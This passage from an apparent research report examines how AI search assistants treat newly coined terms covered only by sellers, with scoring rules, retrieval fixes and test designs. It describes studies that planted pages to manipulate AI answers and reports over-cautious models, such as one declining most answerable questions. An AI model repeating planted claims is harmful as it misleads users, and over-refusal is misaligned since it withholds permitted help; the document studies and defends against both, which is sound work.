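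*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained models on real documents from Wikipedia, scientific papers and the wider web, with titles as labels. Another model wrote extra training questions that restated each fact in several ways, some going from a title to its facts and others from a fact to its title. In models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, these questions raised the share of correct citations by up to 30.2 percentage points compared with only adding the title at the end of each document. Citations kept improving even when the generated text reached 16 times the size of the original collection, so using the method on a full training set could take a very large amount of computation.

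Huang and colleagues also merged near-duplicates under one title, which would help a model treat ten reprints as one source. But a title such as "Tessellated Compliance Explained" doesn't show who wrote the page, so for this purpose a label should name the publisher and, if known, whoever paid for the text.

Some developers could start with a cheaper change, putting each page's web address in front of its text. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that this improves a model's results on standard tests, and that the full address helps more than the domain name alone. Those tests don't measure whether the model can later name the source of a claim.

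#### Labels don't always change belief

A model may also learn a label without becoming more sceptical of the claims it marks. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on false documents, some of which opened with a warning that their purpose was to make models believe something false. When asked, the models easily recognised these documents as untrustworthy, but training on them could still strengthen the models' belief in the claims. Clear signs of falsity reduced this effect only for egregious falsehoods. "Halves audit time" is a plausible claim, so marking it "press release" in the training data might help a model attribute it to Orvane without making the model doubt it.

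*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) gives some reason for optimism. Its models learned which tags marked useful text, then absorbed more from later text with those tags. This may have worked because the models had seen what each tag predicted, whereas a warning only labels a document as false. If so, a developer would need training data with many vendor claims that somebody had later confirmed or refuted.

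### Rewarding abstention and attribution

Fine-tuning can teach a model to decline when it doesn't know a term, but the reward has to make guessing score worse on average than declining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes a scoring rule for tests that would also work as a training reward. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. If *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

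The mix of training questions matters as much as the penalty. Suppose a model can't distinguish real new terms from invented ones but would explain every real term correctly. If half the questions concern invented terms, explaining earns 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, so the model learns to decline every question. If a tenth do, explaining earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the model learns to explain every term, including the invented ones. No mix teaches it to distinguish them without further information, so developers need to let the model search during this training and reward correct explanations that it finds by searching.

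The gains by Anthropic's models on BullshitBench suggest that training can help a great deal, but a model may also start declining questions about real terms.

For contested terms, a developer can reward each claim in an answer separately. "Orvane uses the phrase to mean small, overlapping checks" would earn full marks, as would "Orvane says this halves audit time, but I found no independent test". The bare statement "this halves audit time" would lose marks. Scoring the whole answer at once would take less work, but it could teach the model to be more cautious about everything, including the definition. Rewarding claims separately could teach the model to write "according to" before every sentence, so the training set should include well-established facts for which needless attribution loses marks.

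Yao and colleagues mention another approach, by Pan and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned models on documents with explicit credibility labels covering several dimensions, including the authority of the source. A single label would work poorly for a new term. Orvane's page, for example, deserves a high score on what the phrase means and a low one on whether the method works. The repetition remedy that Schuster and colleagues tested is a narrower form of Pan and colleagues' approach.

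### Changing what retrieval delivers

Retrieval is cheaper to change than training, and the changes can apply even to terms that appeared last week. Developers could have the software automatically search for older names and criticism whenever a term seems new, instead of relying on the model to start those searches.

Extra searches cost money. Ray notes that only paying subscribers, about 6% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, could use the model she watched go through six rounds of reasoning. The wording of the searches matters too. When Guerra and colleagues added "This is an emerging topic, so prioritize discovering newer discussions" to their neutral questions, their planted pages surfaced in 57 of 168 responses, up from 52. That rise is too small to prove much, but it is a reason to search for older names and criticism instead of just asking for newer pages.

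#### Grouping pages by origin

After retrieving pages, software can group those that share an origin and limit how many the model reads from each group. Suppose the model has room for six pages, and the top six results all repeat Orvane's claim. The table uses the earlier guesses, including a starting probability of 20%, and assumes that the model wrongly treats every page as independent.

| Limit per origin | Pages repeating the claim | Model's estimate that the claim is true |
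|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 41% |
| Two pages | 2 | 26% |
| One page | 1 | 23% |

With a limit of one, the model reaches the right estimate even though it still can't count origins. The limit also leaves five places for the trade article and the older research.

Grouping articles incorrectly can discard independent evidence. Suppose two accountants each test Orvane's method, get favourable results, and quote the press release in their articles. If the software treats the articles as copies and drops one, the model receives one favourable test instead of two and estimates 60% when it should estimate 88%. The software should therefore group articles by where their evidence came from, not by shared quotations.

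The software can show the text once and add that ten other sites carry it, rather than hide the copies altogether. Schuster and colleagues found that naming a second source above one table swayed models far less than printing the table twice, so this format should keep the information about the term's use while avoiding most of the undue influence of repetition.

#### Checking whether the text is enough

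A system can also check whether the retrieved pages contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines this check with the model's own confidence to decide when the model should abstain. Among the questions the models did answer, the share of correct answers rose by 2–10%. The method requires an extra judgement for each question, and the models abstain on some questions they would have answered correctly.

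A promotional page can easily pass this check, which tests whether an answer is present but not whether it is credible. Orvane's site, for example, contains a complete answer to "does it halve audit time?" A developer could run the check twice, first on all the pages and then only on those written by people with no stake in the claim. If only the first check passes, the model should attribute the claim to Orvane instead of endorsing it or staying silent. The first check is enough for questions about what the phrase means.

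According to Yao and colleagues, other methods give less weight to sources that have low reliability scores or disagree with the rest. Penalising disagreement is risky for a new term, because if ten sources copy a press release and one accountant measures no saving, the accountant would look like the unreliable source. Guerra and colleagues likewise expect data voids to weaken the two usual defences, filtering and comparing sources, because planted pages look ordinary to a filter and few independent pages exist for comparison.

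### Tracking a data void and filling it

Better retrieval can't find independent pages about a term if nobody has written any. *Data Void Exploits* (Mannino, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) studies how to tell which side dominates a data void and what that side's opponents should publish in response.

Their tracker repeats a search with successively later end dates, which gives a rough picture of what people would have seen at the time. ChatGPT-3.5 labels each of the top 50 results as disinformation, a response to it or irrelevant. The tracker then scores each side by adding up 1 ÷ rank for its pages. Pages at ranks 1, 2 and 4 would score 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, while an opposing page at rank 3 would score 0.33.

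They tried it on searches for Nellie Ohr, whose name appeared in mid-2017 in a conspiracy theory about the investigation into links between Donald Trump's campaign and Russia. Pages promoting the theory filled the results first. Pages for and against it then rose and fell in the rankings for about two years before the rankings settled. The response peaked when large news outlets debunked the theory and public interest was highest. A vendor's phrase rarely gets that kind of attention from the press or the public.

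Mannino and colleagues also simulated the contest as a game. A disinformer and a "mitigator", who publishes counter-content, each have a fixed stock of pages and can add one per turn. More influential pages cost more. The simulation, which used searches over Wikipedia as a stand-in for the web, compared three ways of choosing the next page:

- Random: pick any page.
- Greedy: publish the pages most likely to rank highly first, whatever they cost.
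- Multiobjective: balance likely rank against cost.

Early in a void, an aggressive mitigator did better 95% of the time than one who picked at random. Random picking is a weak baseline, and the result doesn't mean the mitigator outranked the disinformer that often. The greedy strategy also depends on influential pages, so mitigators may have to form alliances or win the support of prominent sites. The paper recommends the multiobjective strategy for mitigators with a limited budget.

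The game's advice is the same for both sides, so it would help Orvane as much as it would help a critic. Orvane also has a reason to publish early, while nobody has a reason to play the mitigator against "tessellated compliance". The tracker is therefore more useful here than the publishing strategy. A developer could apply the same score to the origins of pages. If the trade article came last of the twelve results, pages that trace back to Orvane would account for 97% of the total score, which would be a good trigger for the flag about sellers.

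### Withheld summaries and rules against manipulation

A search company can also decline to summarise thin results. Google told the BBC it was working towards this. Users would then see a list of links with the site names that a summary hides. This is an advantage over a summary without a warning, but they would have to work out what the term means themselves. A chat assistant has no results page, so it would have to show the sources it found.

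Google already shows AI Overviews selectively. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found them on 13.7% of trending searches, but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The shop owner's search, "what is basket empathy scoring?", is a question, so it is the kind that most often gets an Overview. Google's earlier warning banners show how hard the threshold is to set, since they missed nearly all of the low-quality results pages that Robertson and colleagues identified.

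In 2026, Google also updated its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate its generative AI responses. Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from results. The update dates from 15 May and added no new rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Google presented it as a clarification that its existing policies cover AI answers.

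Microsoft revised its Bing guidelines in February. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* reports that they now cover the Copilot assistant and the search results Bing supplies to other AI systems. According to Search Engine Journal, the section on keyword stuffing now also covers text designed to make AI systems cite it.

Google's policy covers sites that copy other people's pages and swap in synonyms, and companies that generate many pages of little value to manipulate rankings. It could apply to Orvane's reworded reprints. But Google's policy against borrowing another site's reputation doesn't apply to press release services, and a single honest page that defines a coined phrase breaks none of these rules, even though an assistant could repeat the page's sales claim as fact.

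The evidence on enforcement is mixed, and most of it comes from people who sell search advice. *Has Google demoted listicles?* (Indig, 2026) cites research that Google began demoting sites built on self-serving "best of" lists in January 2026, and that several software brands lost 29% to 49% of their search visibility within weeks. But *Vendor listicles gain 38% median traffic since Google's January demotion* (Rijo, 2026) reports that vendors' lists had gained 38% in median traffic since then, based on Indig's study of 5.32 million rows of search data. Google may have demoted the worst cases while the tactic kept working for others.

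### The cost to honest newcomers

Any system that favours established websites will delay some true and useful new ideas. A small firm may have a good product with a clear name but no outside coverage. If assistants leave the firm out, fewer people will hear of it, and independent writers will have less reason to test the product. The lack of coverage then seems to justify leaving the firm out. Models already rank invented brand names slightly lower, so a filter would add to an existing disadvantage.

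Filters can improve answers a great deal, as the authority filter did in the experiment by Yao and colleagues, but that experiment used questions that established sites could answer. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that PageRank can be slow to recognise new authorities and may rank a respected specialist blog below a mainstream news aggregator. For a new term, a filter that keeps only the top source could keep a large site that mentions the term in passing and drop the only page that defines it.

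Site authority also does not distinguish honest newcomers from manipulators. A filter based on a site's age would have let through the fabricated pages that Guerra and colleagues put on an established site, and it would block a real firm that registered its domain last month. Google's policy has a similar weakness because Google generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its site.

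Young research fields face the same problem in a milder form. Aggarwal and colleagues coined "generative engine optimization" in a preprint, so at first they were the only source on the phrase. A rule that required independent use would have excluded their paper. A rule based on the website's reputation might have admitted it, but might equally have admitted the bixonimania papers, which also appeared on a preprint server.

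#### Lowering confidence instead of dropping the source

A developer can avoid much of this cost by letting an unknown source count for less instead of for nothing. Suppose an unknown laboratory publishes a test that favours Orvane, and the assistant can't tell whether Orvane secretly paid for it. An honest test would come out in Orvane's favour with probability 0.75 if the claim were true and 0.15 if it were false, as before. A paid one would do so with probability 0.95 or 0.80, the same as Orvane's own claim. If there is a 40% chance that Orvane paid, the likelihood ratio is:

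> (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.95) ÷ (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.80) = 0.83 ÷ 0.41 = 2.02

| How the assistant treats the laboratory's test | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Drops it | 1 | 23% |
| Allows a 40% chance that Orvane paid | 2.0 | 38% |
| Allows a 10% chance that Orvane paid | 3.6 | 52% |
| Trusts it completely | 5 | 60% |

With this design, the laboratory can earn trust by naming its funders, publishing its data and letting a customer confirm the audit hours, whereas with a filter based on age or links it could only wait. Together, these steps could lower the assistant's suspicion from 40% to 10%, though the numbers are guesses.

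Google may already be doing something similar with vendors' lists. Ray (2026) argues in *Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* that Google has separated the pages it cites from the brands it recommends. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that Ray later checked 100 business software searches. Brands that ranked themselves first were missing from the recommendations in 83% of the AI answers that cited their pages. Ray sells advice to companies affected by such changes, and the figure doesn't show whether the brands recommended instead were better or just more familiar. But it suggests that a system can use a seller's page without accepting the seller's claim to be the best.

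The same approach works for definitions. A developer can reserve one place among the pages the model reads for the coiner's own page, even if the site is obscure, and use it only as evidence of what the term means. Some cases are still hard. Guerra and colleagues think that distinguishing planted material from niche or emerging views may ultimately need human judgement, which is slow and expensive.

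Stricter treatment still makes sense when a mistake could injure someone. For a supplement such as Ulvexa, a developer could let the assistant explain what the seller says the product is, but require independent evidence before it reassures a parent.

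## Testing a system on new terms

A test of how a system handles new terms needs to include terms that warrant a plain answer as well as doubtful ones. If all the terms were doubtful, a developer who had changed the system's training or retrieval couldn't tell whether it now handled new terms better or had just become more cautious.

### Four groups of terms

| Group | Example | Good answer, with search |
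|---|---|---|
| Invented, with no web presence | A made-up phrase that no page uses | Say the search found nothing, and label any guess as a guess |
| Real, but covered only by interested sources | "Tessellated compliance", if Orvane existed | Attribute the definition to the seller, and say that sellers wrote all the pages |
| Real, with independent coverage | "Generative engine optimization" | Define it and report what independent writers found |
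| Long established | "Search engine optimization" | Define it without a flag |

The first group is easy to produce. *PhantomBench* contains 62,411 invented terms and names, made by recombining parts of real ones. "Nuclear chemistry", for example, became "entermolecule chemistry". *PhantomBench* excludes anything that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, but when a subset was checked with a web search, 4.6% of them seemed to exist. A tester should therefore search for every invented term on the day of the test.

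The second group takes the most work, because someone has to trace the pages about each term to their origins. It helps to have two people do this separately and keep only the terms they agree on.

The last two groups catch blanket hedging. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests AI agents on questions about satellite images, including 12 that the evidence can't answer, which each agent tried three times. GPT-6 Astra declined in all 36 of these runs and GPT-6 Sol in 35, so they look equally good on these questions. But on recognition questions that had an answer, Astra declined in 38.8% of runs and Sol in 4.6%. In 95% of the runs in which Astra declined, it hadn't looked at any images.

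*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) found a similar problem with multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, eight models declined to answer between 0% and 63% of the time. Removing the right answer raised those rates by only about 5 percentage points on average. A high rate of declining therefore reflected a model's general habits more than whether it had noticed that the answer was missing.

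The third group is there because long-established terms alone wouldn't be enough to catch a system that treats every recent coinage as suspect. Such a system would answer correctly about "search engine optimization" but fail on a new term that independent researchers have examined.

The wording of test questions also affects the results. In *PhantomBench*, Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted invented terms as real 6% of the time when asked whether they existed, but 42% when asked what they meant. Real users mostly ask what a term means. Some test questions should also assume that the product works, such as "How does tessellated compliance halve audit time?"

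### Search off, on and frozen

A tester should put the same terms to the system in three ways.

A test with search turned off shows what the model learned in training and whether it admits the gaps. The right answer about a term found only in marketing may then be "I don't know this term", even though the seller has a page about it.

With search on, the test covers the whole system as users experience it, but the results change from day to day. Guerra and colleagues repeated their questions daily and used a day's results only when more than 80% of each model's outcomes matched those from the previous run. Anyone comparing two systems should run them at the same time.

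In a frozen test, the tester saves one set of pages and gives it to every system. Any difference then comes from how the systems weigh the pages and word their answers. The tester can also change one thing at a time. For example, one folder of Orvane pages could contain a single press release, a second could add nine reprints, and a third could add an accountant's test. A good system would give the same verdict on the first two folders and a different one on the third.

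Comparing the three runs helps to locate a fault. If a system does well with frozen pages but badly with live search, it's probably finding the wrong pages. If it does badly with frozen pages too, better search won't be enough. *PhantomBench* reports that web search often helped commercial assistants to decline questions about non-existent terms, probably because the search found nothing. Search is less likely to help with the second group, for which it finds plenty of pages, all from sellers.

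#### Renewing the set

The labels go out of date. Suppose 10% of the remaining marketing-only terms gain independent coverage every three months. After a year, about 39 of the 60 would still belong in that group. A perfect system would stop flagging the other 21, but a tester using the old labels would count them as misses and record a catch rate of about 66%. Invented terms can also acquire a real meaning, and newer models may have been trained on the test itself.

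Replacing the terms solves this but makes it hard to compare this year's score with last year's, because the new terms may be easier. The best compromise is probably a live set that the tester checks before each run, plus a private set that never changes.

### Four separate scores

A single mark for "good answer" would hide which part had failed. These are the marks that the three sample answers about tessellated compliance would get:

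| | Poor answer | Over-hedged answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the meaning right? | Yes | Too vague to count | Yes |
| Does it attribute the claim about audit time? | No | Leaves the claim out | Yes |
| Does the flag name the true weakness? | No flag | No | Yes |
| Does confidence match accuracy? | Too high on audit time | Too low on meaning | Yes |

Few existing tests score the third of these. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains models to explain why they can't answer, and scores the explanation separately from the refusal. It couldn't do this on an older benchmark because earlier abstention tests lacked the necessary annotations. For new terms, the tester should write down the true weakness in the evidence before seeing any answers. For Orvane, this would be "eleven pages with one origin, and no independent test", so an answer that said only "this may be out of date" would score zero.

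The tester also needs to read the rest of an answer that declines. *PhantomBench* checked 64 such answers by hand and found that 11 (17%) contained false or invented information about something related.

#### The Brier score

The Brier score is a common measure for the fourth question. It is the average squared difference between the probability the model assigned to each claim and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it's false. A perfect score is 0, and a model that assigns 50% to every claim gets 0.25.

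A claim given 95% confidence therefore adds 0.0025 if it's true and 0.9025 if it's false. In the earlier example of 200 vendor claims, 95 of the 100 claims about meaning were true, as were 40 of the 100 claims about results. A model that gave every claim 95% would score (95 × 0.0025 + 5 × 0.9025) ÷ 100 = 0.0475 on the claims about meaning.

| Confidence | Meanings | Results | All 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
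| 95% for everything | 0.048 | 0.543 | 0.295 |
| 67.5% for everything | 0.123 | 0.316 | 0.219 |
| 95% for meanings, 40% for results | 0.048 | 0.240 | 0.144 |

The model in the second row is calibrated on average, but it scores much worse than the one in the third because it doesn't distinguish strong claims from weak ones. A model that refuses every question has no Brier score, so the tester should also report how many claims each system judged.

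The tester can calculate this score only for claims known to be true or false, which rules out most of what vendors say about new products. The tester could use older vendor claims that someone later tested. Fictional pages are less suitable because the right level of confidence would depend on how many of their claims the tester decided to make true, which the system has no way to determine.

### Points for saying "I don't know"

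Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess can then never score worse than "I don't know", so a system maximizes its expected score by always guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing can still raise the score whenever the search fails to settle the question.

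Their alternative is the rule described earlier as a training reward, in which a wrong answer costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. If the system has probability *p* of being right, its average score for answering is:

> *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*)

This beats the zero points for "I don't know" only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a system that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer, while one that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and shouldn't. (The paper lists the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at 67%.)

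Suppose two systems take a test of 100 questions. One guesses when unsure, so it answers every question and gets 70 right. The other answers only 60, gets 57 right, and says "I don't know" to the rest.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Guesser | Cautious system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 54 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 30 |

The rule can also penalise too much caution. *FinCutBench* (2026) put the same 1,800 multiple-choice questions on financial knowledge to several models twice, once with an "I don't know" option and once without. GPT-6 Astra got 53.8% right without the option. When it had the option, it answered only 3.6% of the questions, and 98.4% of those answers were right. At a threshold of 0.5, always answering would score 7.6 points per 100 questions and Astra's cautious approach would score 3.5. At 0.75, always answering would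 score −85 and the cautious approach 3.4. The questions covered January to September 2026, so many may have been about things the model had never seen, and it was reasonable to decline those.

A system can't choose well between these approaches unless the test specifies how heavily mistakes are penalized. Kalai and colleagues therefore want testers to state the confidence threshold in the question. Testers can then repeat the test at several thresholds. A good system should answer fewer questions and make fewer mistakes as the threshold rises.

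Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" don't cover every answer. An answer that defines tessellated compliance correctly and then repeats the claim about audit time is partly right and partly wrong. For new terms, it makes more sense to apply the rule to each claim separately, with a threshold that reflects the stakes.

### How many flags are deserved

Suppose a system flags 45 of 60 marketing-only terms as relying on sellers' claims, but also flags 12 of 60 well-documented terms. It correctly flags 75% of the first group and wrongly flags 20% of the second, which seems respectable.

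Now suppose that only 5% of the questions users really ask are about marketing-only terms. Out of 2,000 questions:

1. 100 concern marketing-only terms, and the system flags 75 of them.
2. 1,900 concern well-documented terms, and it flags 380 of those.
3. It therefore raises 455 flags, of which 75 are deserved. That is about 16%.

Five out of six flags would be wrong, and users would soon have good reason to ignore them. Even if the system caught every marketing-only term, only 100 of its 480 flags (21%) would be correct. Reducing false alarms would help much more. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 4% for half the flags to be correct.

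The false-alarm rate also depends on which well-documented terms are tested. Suppose the 60 were 30 newer terms with independent coverage and 30 long-established ones, and 11 of the 12 false alarms fell on the newer terms. The rate would be 37% for newer terms and 3% for established ones. If nearly all real questions concerned established terms, slightly over half the flags would be correct. A tester should therefore report the two groups separately and weight them by how often users ask about each.

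#### Sampling error

Sixty terms is a small sample. The standard error on 45 of 60 is:

> √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 60) = 0.056

The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured catch rate, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 86%. A rival system that caught 50 of 60 might not really be better.

The interval for 12 false alarms out of 60 runs from about 10% to 30%. With a catch rate of 75%, the share of flags that are deserved could be anywhere from 12% to 28%. Even a system with no false alarms on 60 terms could have a true rate of nearly 5%, so 60 terms are too few to confirm that a system has reached the 4% target. Confirming that would take at least 74 terms with no false alarms, and a few hundred would be much safer.

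Asking about each of 60 terms three times produces 180 answers, but they provide less information than one answer about each of 180 terms. Guerra and colleagues found that some data voids were much easier to exploit than others, so answers about the same term tend to be similar. Money is better spent on testing more terms than on repeating questions.

### What existing tests can lend

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets into a set of more than 35,000 questions that models shouldn't answer outright, including questions with false premises and ones whose answers have changed since training. One of its methods would transfer well to new terms. It takes ordinary mathematics and science questions, removes the information needed to solve them, and tests models on both versions. But it counts both a bare "I don't know" and a partial answer with caveats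 as abstentions, so the good answer about Orvane would score the same as a refusal.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) came closer to marketing terms by inventing businesses, events and product brands. Two models proposed names, a third combined them, and the researchers dropped any name that a web search found. They can generate a new set of names for every test, so developers can't easily train on the answers.

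They also measured how often models refused questions that Wikipedia could answer. Llama 3.1 405B accepted 7% of the invented names but refused 57% of the Wikipedia questions, while GPT-4o accepted 42% and refused 4%. Both models are old, but the comparison shows why a test needs both numbers.

The frozen test could follow *NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had GPT-4o write 15 fictional series of news events and 1,800 articles about them, so no system could answer from memory. They then removed particular articles, so that the same question could be answered from one set but not from the other. On a sample of the questions, GPT-4 Turbo got 84% to 88% right when the evidence was complete, but recognised a false premise only 15% of the time.

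Their main score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions:

> 2 × *a* × *u* ÷ (*a* + *u*)

A system that refuses everything gets *a* = 0 and scores zero. The formula gives 77% for the flags in the earlier example, with 75% caught and 80% of well-documented terms left alone. That is a fairer summary than the catch rate alone, but it doesn't show that most flags would be mistaken in real use.

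*NeoQA* also suggests a risk in having a model write the test. When GPT-4 Turbo was given no articles and had to pick one of four answers, it got 54% of one type of question right, about twice the rate of chance. Glockner and colleagues found no obvious clues in the questions, and suspect that one model can predict what a similar model would have written. Testers should always run the questions without the evidence first.

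Neither these tests nor BullshitBench covers the central case, a term with many relevant pages that agree with one another and all come from the seller. The easiest way to build a test for this case may be to extend *NeoQA*. Schuster and colleagues have already reused its fictional people and products, attributing conflicting facts about them to newspapers, agencies and social media users. A tester could use sellers, resellers and customers as the sources instead.

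### Bias in model judges

Marking thousands of answers by hand takes a lot of work, so testers usually have another model do it. Kirichenko and colleagues used a small Llama model, which was right on 88% of the answers that people had also marked. Even at that accuracy, its errors could badly distort the false-alarm rate.

Suppose a judge with 88% accuracy is wrong 12% of the time, whether or not an answer contains a flag. If the judge's labels give a false-alarm rate of 20% on well-documented terms, the true rate is (0.20 − 0.12) ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.12), or about 11%. By the same correction, a measured catch rate of 75% becomes 83%. Correcting both rates raises the share of flags that are deserved from 16% to 29%. Testers should measure the judge's errors separately for each group of terms and correct for them.

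Judges can also be biased. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reprints the instructions for the *AbstentionBench* judge, which include a label for whether the model should abstain. A judge given the expected result may grade a vague answer too leniently. It would be safer to give the judge the facts about a term, such as who wrote the pages, but not the term's group or the name of the system being tested.

A model used as a judge may share weaknesses with the systems it marks. *PhantomBench* used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge several Gemini models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. On a sample of 120 answers, the judge agreed with four people at least as well as they agreed with one another. This suggests that it can tell whether an answer abstains, which is a fairly simple question. It is harder to decide whether the claim "multiple sources confirm" is justified, and a judge swayed by repetition might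 accept it. People should mark a sample of the answers that make such claims, and judge models from different developers should mark the rest.

### Planting invented terms on the public web

A frozen test can't show whether a search engine would find a seller's page, or how soon. To measure that, researchers have put pages about invented terms on the public web. But while Liu and colleagues had their articles online, any user who asked about the fictional Cactus Gravity Protocol could have received a false answer.

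Guerra and colleagues took several precautions:

- They invented all the people and organisations on their pages, and checked that the names didn't match real ones.
- They avoided medical advice, and rejected one coined term because it promoted a made-up health regimen that could have hurt someone.
- They didn't promote the pages, and took them offline afterwards.
- They turned off the setting that lets OpenAI train on their ChatGPT conversations.

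These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. Taking a page down doesn't delete copies already on other sites or in training collections, and one platform in Liu and colleagues' study kept citing deleted articles for days. A disclaimer on the page isn't enough either, as the obvious jokes in the bixonimania papers showed.

Guerra and colleagues released their full set of invented claims, which lets others check their work. But a search for one of their terms may now lead to a paper explaining that it's fake, so testers can't reuse it as a term with no web presence. Glockner and colleagues released *NeoQA* in encrypted form to keep it out of training data, and a tester could do the same with a list of terms.

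Developers can learn most of what they need to know about new terms without planting pages. Saved and fictional pages are enough to test whether a system attributes claims, counts origins and chooses the right flag. Planting pages is easier to justify when the question is about search, the subject is harmless and the researchers have a plan for removing the pages. Even then, the researchers should tell the affected companies what they found, as Liu and colleagues did.
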